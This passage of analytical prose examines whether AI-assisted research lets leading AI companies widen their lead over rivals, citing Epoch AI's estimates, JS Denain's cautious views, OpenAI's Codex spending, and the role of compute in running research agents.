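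The leaders' own models could widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. If AI makes research faster, a company with a better model can build the next one sooner. In April, Epoch AI thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Its researcher JS Denain was still cautious in September, when he spoke to Lambert (2026) in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. The most striking evidence he had seen was that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, was doubling every month. Some of that spending may have replaced earlier use of ChatGPT, and Denain did not consider it strong evidence that AI research would start to accelerate on its own within six months.

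Trailing developers can also use AI for research, including the leaders' public models where they have access. The leader's exclusive advantage is therefore the gap between its internal model and the best model its rivals can use, which was a matter of months in 2026. But AI systems that do research also need chips, and a company with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many.
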